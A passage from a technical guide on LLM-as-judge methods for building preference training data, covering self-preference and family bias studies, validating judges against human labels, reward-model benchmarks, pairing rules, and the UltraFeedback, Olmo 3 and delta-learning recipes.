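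A commenter on the paper's forum page proposes a simpler explanation. A judge in effect checks an answer by answering the question again, and two attempts by one model tend to agree. A judge that makes the mistake in answer C will therefore choose C. This looks like self-preference if the same model wrote C, but the judge would choose C regardless of who wrote it.

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. To allow for this, researchers compare the judge's choices with correct labels. Suppose a judge's own answer is better on 60 of 100 prompts, and the judge picks it on 54 of those and on 16 of the other 40. It has picked its own answer 70 times when that answer was better only 60 times, an apparent bias of 10 points. But the 16 cases where it wrongly picked its own answer could still come from an inability to judge hard questions.

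Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, dealt with quality by comparing answers that were about equally good. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs in both orders. The researchers calculated:

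self-preference = share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer in both orders − the same share for a designated answer when other models wrote both

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest self-preference, at 30.7 points. It picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a comparison figure of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −22.9 points (19.3% against 42.2%). Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly disfavoured themselves and three showed no significant effect. LongCat favoured itself even though it was otherwise a good judge, picking the better answer in 87% of pairs with a large difference in quality.

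The design's comparison figure measures how often the judge makes a firm choice between other models' answers, but it doesn't measure how much other judges like LongCat's answers. If LongCat writes in a style that most judges prefer, its votes for its own answers will therefore count as self-preference. The equal pairs are also only roughly equal, since the two scoring models were within 0.25 points of each other on 48.4% of answers. On hard borderline cases, the equal and unequal labels matched people's groupings 79.8% of the time.

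Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, address the problem of hard questions. They take prompts on which the judge wrote the worse answer and record how likely it is to vote for that answer. Then they replace it with another model's answer that also lost to the same opponent:

self-preference = P(vote for its own worse answer) − P(vote for another model's worse answer)

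If the judge votes for its own wrong answers 40% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 37% of the time, only 3 points depend on authorship. The researchers repeated four earlier sets of experiments with this control. These are some of the results:

| Task | Judge | Votes for own worse answer | Self-preference after control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | Llama 3.2 3B | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
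| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | Gemma 2 27B | 43.2% | +0.9 points |
| MMLU | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| CNN news summaries | GPT-4 | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

On MATH500, the control reduced measured self-preference by an average of 98.76% across 11 judges. Several judges' reductions exceeded 100% because their measured self-preference fell below zero. These offset the smaller reduction for Qwen2.5-72B, which kept a clear preference, though on only 20 problems. On MMLU, 7 of the 11 judges still favoured themselves significantly. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that these judges may respond to persuasive styles learned in training, but they didn't test this.

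The tests on news summaries are especially informative because they repeat the experiments that started the debate. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo each chose their own worse summaries less often than they chose other models' worse summaries. Across all the tests, about a tenth of the measured self-preference remained after the control, and about half of the results were still statistically significant.

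This control isn't perfect either, because two losing answers can be bad in different ways. The researchers also tried using only other models' answers that made the same mistake, and got consistent results. On subjective tasks, language models labeled which answer was better. The judges are also old models, mostly Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2.

Ansari and colleagues tested newer models and kept the answer fixed while changing the judge. Every model ranked all eight answers to each medical question without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

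self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the result is 2. A model doesn't get a high result just for writing good answers, because all the judges rank the same text.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. This self-preference was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked its answers first overall, and its self-preference was 0.97 places. The two Qwen models showed self-preference even though they usually placed their own answers below the competition.

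Part of the 1.22 places arises because a judge that ranks its own answer higher moves other answers down, which worsens the ranks those answers get from outside judges. If every judge raised its own answer equally, about 1.07 places would come from judges raising their own answers and 0.15 from their moving others down.

The three designs can support different conclusions because each holds something different constant:

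| Study | What stays the same | What can still distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Quality, as two other models score it | A style that most judges like |
| Roytburg and colleagues | The judge, the prompt and the losing outcome | Losing answers that are bad in different ways |
| Ansari and colleagues | The answer | The answer's own model may be right and the others wrong |

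Ansari and colleagues can't yet rule out that last possibility, because their review by physicians is unfinished. Still, it would be odd if all eight models were the best judges of their own work. The evidence fits many current judges having a real preference for their own answers, though it is much smaller than it appears from the raw votes and varies greatly between models. There is also little reason to think that judges must recognise their own answers to favour them. Showing the models' names reduced self-preference slightly, by 0.09 places, and most of the effect was present with the names hidden.

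Hiding the author's name is therefore a weak remedy. Removing the rubric didn't reduce self-preference in the medical study, and Ansari and colleagues cite work by Pombal and colleagues in which it persisted even with objective yes-or-no rubrics. Yang and colleagues had more success when they made the judge pick a winner on each of five criteria and took the majority. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased judges, though LongCat's reduction of 69.9% was much larger than the others'. The method also makes each call longer. Asking the judge to reason first didn't reliably reduce self-preference in either Yang's or Roytburg's experiments.

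### Judges from the same family

One remedy is to use a different model as the judge, but a closely related model may have similar preferences. Awuni and colleagues tested this with models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. The judges made 9,312 comparisons of answers from all four families, none of which included the judge's own answers.

Comparing a judge's votes with other judges' votes on the same answers shows whether it favours its own family. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7% of the available votes, while the other three judges gave them 42.1%, a difference of 7.6 points. The Qwen judge favoured Qwen answers by the same amount, giving them 62.0% while the other judges gave them 54.4%. Without this comparison, the Yi judge would look neutral and the Qwen judge strongly biased, because the share of votes a judge gives its own family mostly measures how good that family's answers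 are. These shares had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' Bradley-Terry scores.

With the corrected measure, judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Adding human judgments of quality to the analysis didn't reduce the effect. Awuni and colleagues also found that judges gave each token about twice the probability, on average, when the text came from their own family. When they accounted for this, the family effect shrank by 61%. Familiar wording may therefore be part of the cause, but the researchers caution that the 61% doesn't measure how much of the effect it causes. A direct test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

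These are older, open models. In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher, on average, than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's ranking of its own answers, so it can't separate family preference from self-preference.

Drawing judges from several families reduces the influence of any one family, at the cost of more calls and perhaps some weaker judges. In Awuni and colleagues' data, panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates gave a different result from the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Even a balanced panel gains less when its judges make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, then n judges are worth this many independent ones:

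effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 provide about as much information as two independent judges. Kohli's 2026 paper *Nine judges, two effective votes*, which Awuni and colleagues cite, has the same ratio in its title.

### Preference leakage

Models can also resemble each other because one was trained on the other's outputs. Suppose a developer has a large model write thousands of example answers, fine-tunes a small model on them, and then asks the large model to compare the small model with a rival. The small model's answers now resemble the large model's in some ways, so the judge may favour them for reasons unrelated to quality. A test of whether the judge prefers its own answers wouldn't detect this, because the judge didn't write either answer.

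Li, Sun and colleagues named this problem in *Preference Leakage* (2025). They count a judge as related to the model that wrote the training data if the two are the same model, one inherits from the other, or both belong to the same family. In their experiments, judges favoured models trained on data from related models. They describe the bias as widespread and harder to detect than biases identified earlier.

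Leakage can make a training method look better than it is, especially when one commercial model writes the examples, labels the preferences and grades the result. The developer can repeat part of the comparison with a judge from an unrelated model family and see whether the trained model's lead shrinks. Choosing that judge requires a record of which models wrote the training data, and that record may not exist for a model that someone else trained.

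## Testing the judge against people and known answers

A judge's biases vary with the model, the task and the prompt, so published results can't show how well a particular judge will do on a developer's own data. Before using the judge's labels, the developer has to test the same judge, with the same prompt, on the kind of pairs it will label.

*PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal work, compared three candidate judges with human experts. Three legal experts graded every response to a sample of at least 10% of the questions in each area of law. The researchers then chose Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, the judge whose scores were closest to the experts'. The best of three judges could still be too poor to use, so a developer also needs a pass mark.

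### Labelling a sample

The sample should be real prompts, drawn at random, with answers from the policy the developer is about to train. Public datasets often pair answers from different models, and these are easier to tell apart than two answers from the same model.

People then use the criteria in the judge's prompt to pick the better answer in each pair, or choose "tie" or "neither", and note which criterion decided it. They see the answers in random order and aren't told which model wrote them or what the judge chose.

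The judge's choice should be hidden from labellers because seeing it can change their minds. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's judgments that differed from their own. People called the judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some were presumably correcting a mistake, while others may have been swayed by a plausible explanation. If labellers saw the judge's choice first, their measured agreement with the judge would be too high.

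Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends revising the judge's prompt until its verdicts consistently match people's on one set of examples, then testing it on new inputs. The second test is needed because a prompt can score well on the first set partly by luck. Suppose ten versions of a prompt would each agree with people 78% of the time in the long run, and their errors are independent. The best of the ten will score about 82.5% on a set of 200 pairs, but only about 78% on new pairs.

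How many people should label each pair depends on what the developer wants to measure. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. In the simulations, labeling many examples with a few people each worked better for measuring agreement with the majority. Capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten people per example.

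Three people per pair are enough to give a majority and to measure how often people agree. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common of three labels, agreement with the researchers' own choices rose from 72% to 77%. Three labels on each of 200 pairs would cost $600 to $6,000 at Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 a label, and more if the labellers must be experts.

### What 80% agreement means

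If the judge agrees with people on a share p of n pairs, the 95% interval around that share is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 80% agreement on 200 pairs, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. The margin is 11.1 points with 50 pairs and 2.8 with 800. The formula assumes the pairs are independent, so the six pairs from the shirt question give less information than six pairs from different prompts.

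Comparing two judges on the same pairs needs a different calculation, because only the pairs that one judge gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose one judge scores 84% and the other 80%, and that only the first is right on 18 pairs and only the second is right on 10. If the judges were equally good, each of those 28 pairs would be like a coin flip. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 would then happen almost 20% of the time, so the four-point lead could easily be luck.

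Part of any agreement is chance. Cohen's kappa, mentioned earlier, removes that part:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge and the people each choose the first answer half the time, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance. Agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of 0.30/0.50, or 0.6, and the interval above becomes 0.49 to 0.71. If both chose the first answer 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 68%, and 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.375.

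Interpreting a judge's rate of agreement with people also requires knowing how often people agree with each other. On one set of summaries, Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A judge that agreed with people 80% of the time would look slightly better than a person by this standard.

It can do so without being perfect. Suppose each person picks the answer that most people prefer with probability a, independently of everyone else. Two people then agree with probability:

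a² + (1 − a)²

Suppose each person picks the majority's answer with the same probability on every pair, independently of other people and of the judge. If two people agree 75% of the time, that probability is about 85%. A judge that always picked the majority's answer would then agree with any one person about 85% of the time, and a judge with 80% agreement would be picking the majority's answer on about 92% of pairs. These figures are rough because real pairs differ in difficulty, but they show why a judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other.

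### When the average hides a failure

In this invented test of 200 pairs, the judge agrees with people 80% of the time overall:

| What decided the person's choice | Pairs | Judge agreed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 90 | 79 | 88% |
| Tone | 70 | 60 | 86% |
| Accuracy | 40 | 21 | 53% |

When accuracy decides which answer is better, the judge's choices are close to chance, so it could well choose C over A in the shirt example. With only 40 such pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the developer should collect more before deciding how serious the problem is.

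An average agreement rate can hide a judge's failure on close pairs. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of 150 easy pairs and 50% of 50 close ones averages 80%. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more often when the two models behind the answers differed more in quality. Close pairs also become more common as training improves the policy, because the policy then writes fewer answers that are easy to reject.

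Someone should read all 40 disagreements and decide whether the judge was wrong, the person was wrong or both choices were defensible. Sorting the disagreements by the reasons people gave is safer than relying on the judge's own scores on each criterion, which may not explain its choice. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) measured how well judges' overall verdicts followed from such scores and found that many widely used judges didn't faithfully apply the scheme they were given.

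### From human preferences to right answers

Zheng and colleagues' study provided early evidence, using the MT-Bench question set, that model judges could stand in for people. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. By the calculation above, a judge that always picked the majority's answer would have agreed with people about 89% of the time.

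MT-Bench no longer separates judges well. When *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges on it in March and April 2026, the judges' agreement with people ranged only from 78.8% to 85.1%. The researchers stress that 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap between the two figures to chance agreement. But they put chance agreement at about a third, which would give a kappa of 0.78. Ties probably explain most of the gap, because the percentage excludes pairs that people called ties and the kappa apparently includes them.

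Human preferences are also a poor standard when people can't easily tell which answer is right. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses questions with known answers. The researchers had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions on which it gave both correct and incorrect answers, and paired one of each. Because both answers came from the same model, their style gave a judge little help in telling which was correct. The 350 pairs cover knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and programming (42).

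The judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its verdicts contradict each other. A judge that flipped a coin each time would score 25%, while one that guessed once per pair and kept its answer would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 56.6%, which Tan and colleagues describe as just slightly better than guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting.

Newer models do far better. In *Reliability without Validity*, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6%. That test used easier scoring, with one verdict per pair and no penalty for contradictions. GPT-4o's score also rose, but only to 66.7%, so the easier scoring can explain only part of the improvement.

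JudgeBench also provides evidence on whether judging is easier than answering. GPT-4o was about as accurate at judging the pairs (56.6%) as at solving the underlying problems (54.6%). It was better at judging than solving in mathematics (75.0% against 58.9%) but worse in programming (59.5% against 73.8%). The pairs are also unusually hard for the model that wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on pairs made from its own answers. A developer who uses one model as both policy and judge should therefore test it on its own answers.

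*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made choosing harder by giving most prompts one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts came from real users and had not been released before. This table compares Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, the highest-scoring reward model in the paper's April 2026 version, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge.

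| Part | Prompts | What it tests | Skywork | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Spotting factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Rules such as "answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Finding the correct solution | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Refusing or complying when appropriate | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | Rejecting off-topic answers | 98.4 | 80.5 |
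| Ties | 102 | Treating equally valid answers alike | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Gemini would be the better choice for mathematics despite its lower average score. The general-purpose judges in this comparison date from 2025, so current models may score higher. Some of the labels also depend on model judgment. For factuality, the researchers kept an answer when two language models agreed on whether it was accurate, then spot-checked the results.

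A judge that ranks high on one benchmark may rank low on another. In *Reliability without Validity*, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The paper recommends testing judges on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.

### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

Benchmark scores predict best-of-n results fairly well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from one policy on tasks that included mathematics, programming and following instructions. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. This figure includes both weak and strong reward models, so it is less informative about a choice between two good ones.

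Benchmark scores are much more weakly linked to results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but suitable ones with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies with similar averages, roughly equal to the 60.3 of a policy trained with DPO.

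A reward model's suitability depended on how well it matched the policy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different model than the policy did, or when it was trained on a different mix of prompts from the one used in reinforcement learning. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the Tülu policy despite high benchmark scores, even though Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu descend from the same Llama 3.1 base. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own policy instead of using the finished reward model.

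The risk is probably smaller for a judge that only labels pairs, because the developer can take labels from any model family and use them to train a reward model that starts from the same checkpoint as the policy. The experiment didn't test this arrangement with different judges.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF, so the benchmark could mislead developers choosing between them. Developers can use a benchmark score to rule out a bad judge or reward model, but to choose between good ones, they need to do a small training run with each.

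### Clinical answers in Rwanda

Medical answers are hard to assess with general benchmarks, particularly outside English. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, six senior doctors recruited through a district hospital in Rwanda rated answers by local clinicians and five language models. The sample for rating was 416 cases in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. At about $9.17 per rating, rating each case once cost roughly $4,800.

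Suppose a developer tested a judge against ratings like these on 11 criteria, and the judge matched the clinicians on only 4. The developer could use the judge for those 4 and leave the other 7 to clinicians. The developer couldn't identify those 4 from a single score averaged over all 11.

For preference labels, it isn't enough for a judge's average rating to match the clinicians' average. The developer needs to compare their verdicts answer by answer. If the clinicians and the judge each reject 20 of 100 answers, their averages are the same, but if they reject none of the same answers, they disagree on 40.

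Each language also needs its own check, because MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench are all in English. At 80% agreement, the margin of error would be 3.8 points for 416 English cases and 7.5 points for 108 Kinyarwanda cases, so a problem in Kinyarwanda would be harder to detect.

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports high agreement between its judge and physicians on answers to patients' questions about medical procedures. The researchers still don't consider the judge equivalent to a physician. They suggest using it to screen large numbers of answers and sending uncertain or safety-sensitive ones to people.

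### Google's audit method

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes Google's October 2026 guidance, a three-part method for auditing judges.

The first check is to give the judge the same output several times and measure how much its scores vary. Large variation suggests that the rubric is too ambiguous. But a judge can be consistent and still be inaccurate. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 across repeated runs, where 1 is perfect, yet its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29.

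The second part is to compare the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, such as kappa. Google warns that a lenient judge can look accurate when most of the test answers are good. If 90 of 100 answers are good and the judge passes all of those and 8 of the 10 bad ones, it agrees with the experts 92% of the time, but its kappa is only 0.31.

Google's third recommendation is to use several judges, with a separate evaluator for each criterion and at least two different models scoring the same output. Separate evaluators are meant to stop polished writing from raising the score for accuracy, though they hardly changed agreement with people in Huynh and colleagues' essay experiment. Google suggests that comparing the two models' scores can reveal a decline in judging quality without immediate human review.

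Models starting to disagree is a useful warning, but agreement between them doesn't show that they are right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, points out that models can agree because they share a bias or have memorised the same rule of thumb.

### A pass-or-fail check

Pass marks should depend on how much harm a wrong label can do, and the developer should set them before seeing the results. This set would suit an ordinary chat assistant:

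1. Fix the judge model, its prompt and its settings. Draw 200 new pairs that played no part in writing the prompt, and have three people label each pair blind.
2. Run the judge at least three times in each order, with caching off so that the service doesn't return a stored response. The judge fails if the first answer wins less than 40% or more than 60% of the time.
3. Calculate agreement and kappa. The judge fails if it agrees with individual people less often than they agree with each other.
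4. Repeat the comparison for each criterion, with at least 50 pairs for each. The judge fails on any criterion where agreement is below 70%.
5. Add 100 pairs with a known right answer, including wrong answers that are warm, long or confident. The judge fails if it gets more than five wrong.

Some of these pass marks are lenient. With 50 pairs, 70% agreement has a margin of error of nearly 13 percentage points, and five errors in 100 could reflect a true error rate as high as about 11%. Medical or legal uses need stricter pass marks and more pairs.

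A judge that fails on one criterion may still be useful for the others. If the developer changes the prompt after a failure, the next test needs new pairs, because the old ones have influenced the prompt.

The developer should repeat the full check after any change to the judge, its prompt or the criteria, and whenever users' requests or languages change. The developer also needs a new sample after each round of training, because the policy's answers will have changed.

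A commercial judge can change without notice because providers sometimes update hosted models silently, as *Reliability without Validity* warns. A cheap safeguard is to rerun 100 stored pairs before every large batch of labels. If the judge normally changes its verdict on about 2 of them and now changes it on 12, the developer should stop and repeat the full check.

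## Building preference pairs from judged candidates

A judge produces a ranking or a table of win probabilities, so the developer still has to decide which candidates to pair for training. In the invented verdicts from earlier, the judge ranked the shirt answers A, C, B, D, putting C, the wrong answer, second. The pairing rule determines how much that mistake affects the training data.

### Pairing the shirt answers

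| Rule | Pairs | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A over D | None, because both are correct |
| Best against a random lower answer | A over B, C or D | One chance in three of getting A over C |
| Every pair | A over B, C and D; C over B and D; B over D | One pair penalises the wrong answer and two reward it |
| Every pair, with probabilities | The same six, with labels from 0.55 to 0.80 | The wrong answer still gains, but less |

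Pairing the best candidate with the worst gives the widest gap in the judge's scores. But A and D both give $66 and differ mainly in tone and how much working they show. A policy trained on this pair may become friendlier, but it learns nothing about getting the sum right.

Preferring A over C is the pair that trains the model to be accurate. Pairing the best answer with a randomly chosen lower-ranked one produces this pair a third of the time, so 3,000 prompts like this one would yield about 1,000 such pairs.

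Taking every pair uses all the judge's verdicts, but those include C over B and C over D. C wins two of its three comparisons, so on balance the data favour the wrong amount. Prompts with more candidates also get more weight, because they yield more pairs.

Checking accuracy before pairing solves most of this problem. If a program checks the amount and moves C to the bottom, the order becomes A, B, D, C, and pairing the best with the worst gives A over C. Where no program can check the answers, the developer can ask the judge for a separate verdict on accuracy and, if any candidate is inaccurate, use one as the rejected answer in the pair.

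### Keeping the probabilities

The judge gave C only a 0.55 probability of beating B. Storing that as "C over B" treats a near coin flip as a certainty. A soft label keeps the 0.55, and a reward model can train on it by minimising:

loss = −[p × ln P + (1 − p) × ln(1 − P)]

Here p is the judge's probability and P is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the two scores. The loss is smallest when P equals p, which happens when the scores differ by ln(p / (1 − p)). This difference is 0.20 for C over B and 1.39 for A over D. With a hard label, p is 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

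Training pushes the score difference with strength p − P. If the two scores start out equal, the push toward C over B is 0.05 with the soft label and 0.5 with the hard label.

Soft labels reduce the damage from C's wins but don't eliminate it. The correct answers win one of their three comparisons with C under hard labels and 0.60 + 0.45 + 0.30 = 1.35 under soft labels, which is 45% and still less than half.

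Soft labels also depend on the judge's probabilities being about right. If people agree with only 70% of the verdicts that the judge gives a probability of 0.9, the label for those verdicts should be 0.7. The developer can check this on the human-labelled sample by grouping verdicts with similar probabilities and comparing each group with people's choices. If the judge reasons before answering, the share of repeated runs that prefer an answer is a better soft label than the judge's token probabilities.

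Another option is to drop pairs on which the judge has low confidence. A cutoff of 0.65 removes C over B, but it also removes A over C, which had a probability of 0.60, and keeps C over D, which had 0.70. The filter removes the only pair that teaches accuracy and keeps one that rewards the wrong answer, because the judge's confidence reflects its preferences and not whether the sum is right.

### UltraFeedback's recipe

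The Allen Institute for AI built the preference data for its Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models with a recipe from 2023, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, developed in four steps:

1. **Prompts.** They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, aiming to cover instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.
2. **Answers.** For each prompt they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to Pythia-12B. Each model also received a randomly drawn principle, such as one about honesty, to make the answers more varied.
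3. **Ratings.** GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 on each of the four aspects. It saw all four answers to a prompt together and gave a reason for each score. This produced over a million ratings of 255,864 answers.
4. **Pairs.** The dataset's statistics list 340,025 pairs. Pairing every answer with every other would give 383,802, and ties presumably account for the difference.

A simpler version of the last step keeps one pair per prompt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes it as taking the highest-scoring answer as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected.

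Cui and colleagues deliberately included several sizes of the same model family in the pool. The same writing style then appeared in both good and bad answers, so a reward model couldn't identify the better answer by style alone.

A reward model trained only on this data predicted people's choices 66.8% of the time on average across four human-labelled datasets. Adding human comparisons to the training data raised the average to 71.0%. When Cui and colleagues replaced the four ratings with one overall rating, the average fell to 69.9%. Rating each aspect separately may have made the ratings more precise, but GPT-4 also gave the overall ratings one answer at a time, without seeing the other three, so either difference or both could explain the drop.

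### Olmo 3: better models, no better data

By 2025 the obvious way to improve this recipe was to use better models. When the Allen Institute for AI tried this for Olmo 3, an open model family, it didn't work. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that they replaced the judge, GPT-4o, with GPT-4.1 and updated the pool of models that wrote the answers. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter development model with DPO on several versions of the data:

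| Preference data | Average score on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (model before preference training) | 51.9 |
| Older data from OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and answer models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the lowest-scoring answer rejected | 57.4 |
| Strong model over weak model, no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and strong-weak pairs together | 60.4 |

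The average barely changed, although individual scores rose and fell by large amounts. With the newer models, the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 84.5 to 80.8, and the score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model grades chat answers, rose from 35.2 to 47.5.

Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the new answer models were too good. If four strong models all answer the shirt question with $66 and a line of working, the best and worst answers differ only in minor wording. The team therefore included answers from weaker models in every set of candidates and always used the lowest-scoring candidate as the rejected answer. Together these changes raised the average by two points.

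The team also built pairs without a judge. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B, which has about a fiftieth of the parameters, wrote the rejected one. Training on these pairs worked about as well as training on the improved judged pairs, and combining the two worked better than either alone. But about 70% of the combination's lead over the unjudged pairs came from one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. On the other eight benchmarks, the lead averaged about one point.

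Both kinds of pairs were biased towards longer answers. In a fifth of the judged pairs, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. For strong-weak pairs the figure was 564 tokens, because larger models tend to write more. For general chat and multi-turn conversations, Ettinger and colleagues kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. They didn't apply the limit to mathematics or code, where longer answers often contain necessary working.

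The filter made the policy's answers much shorter and lowered its scores on mathematics benchmarks. In informal tests, though, the team almost always preferred the shorter answers. The model with shorter answers also scored better after the next stage of reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that concise answers made better use of the limited tokens allowed in that stage.

Adding more pairs didn't always improve scores. With strong-weak data, scores on AlpacaEval and a logic benchmark stopped rising at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on a mathematics competition kept rising for longer. Adding more programming prompts lowered programming scores. The team tuned the amount of data, and the final dataset for the Instruct models drew on 259,922 prompts.

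### The delta learning hypothesis

Olmo 3's strong-weak pairs are based on the delta learning hypothesis, which Geng, Ivison and colleagues proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). According to this hypothesis, a policy can learn from the gap in quality between two answers even when neither is better than what it already writes. In that case, fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone would be useless or harmful, because the policy would be copying answers no better than its own.

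Geng and colleagues tested this with a quality they could count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings on average. They trained it in several ways:

| Training data | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model towards using three headings. DPO trained it to favour more headings, and it went far beyond the data, until it was turning nearly every word into a heading. This strongly supports the hypothesis, but it also shows the danger that the policy can exaggerate any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers, including one the developer never meant to reward.

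The gains on ordinary tasks were much smaller. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers over those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The 8B model's average score over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning it on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preference pairs lowered it to 63.2.

In a larger test, Geng and colleagues rebuilt the preference data for Tülu 3 without any strong models. The original recipe used answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o ratings. In the replacement, they always labeled Qwen 2.5 3B's answer as preferred over Qwen 2.5 1.5B's, regardless of which was better. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks.

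Geng and colleagues also prove, for logistic regression, that a student can improve by learning from the difference between two poor teachers, even when learning from either one alone would make it worse. Roughly, errors that both teachers make cancel out. If the strong and weak models both wrongly answer $68, the pair neither favours nor penalises that answer. If only the weak model makes the mistake, training on the pair favours the correct answer, even though no one has checked the sum.

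### When style gives away the label

Pairing the same two models on every prompt has a drawback that Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examine. The two models differ in habits as well as quality, and a policy can learn the habits instead. Suppose a classifier tries to identify the chosen answer from one stylistic feature, such as bullet points. If the two models write independently, its accuracy is:

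accuracy = ½ + ½ × |share of chosen answers with the feature − share of rejected answers with it|

If the strong model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the weak model in 30%, the classifier is right 75% of the time without considering quality. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. The overall figure can also hide stronger cues, because one model may use more bullet points than the other in mathematics and fewer in chat.

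With many models in the pool, one that often uses bullet points will sometimes write the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one, so bullet points become a weaker cue to which answer was chosen. Some of the cue remains if better models generally use more bullet points or if the judge favors answers that have them.

A classifier that used only formatting features, not length, could separate chosen from rejected answers to school mathematics problems. It scored 83% for one pair of OLMo 2 models and 100% for another, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

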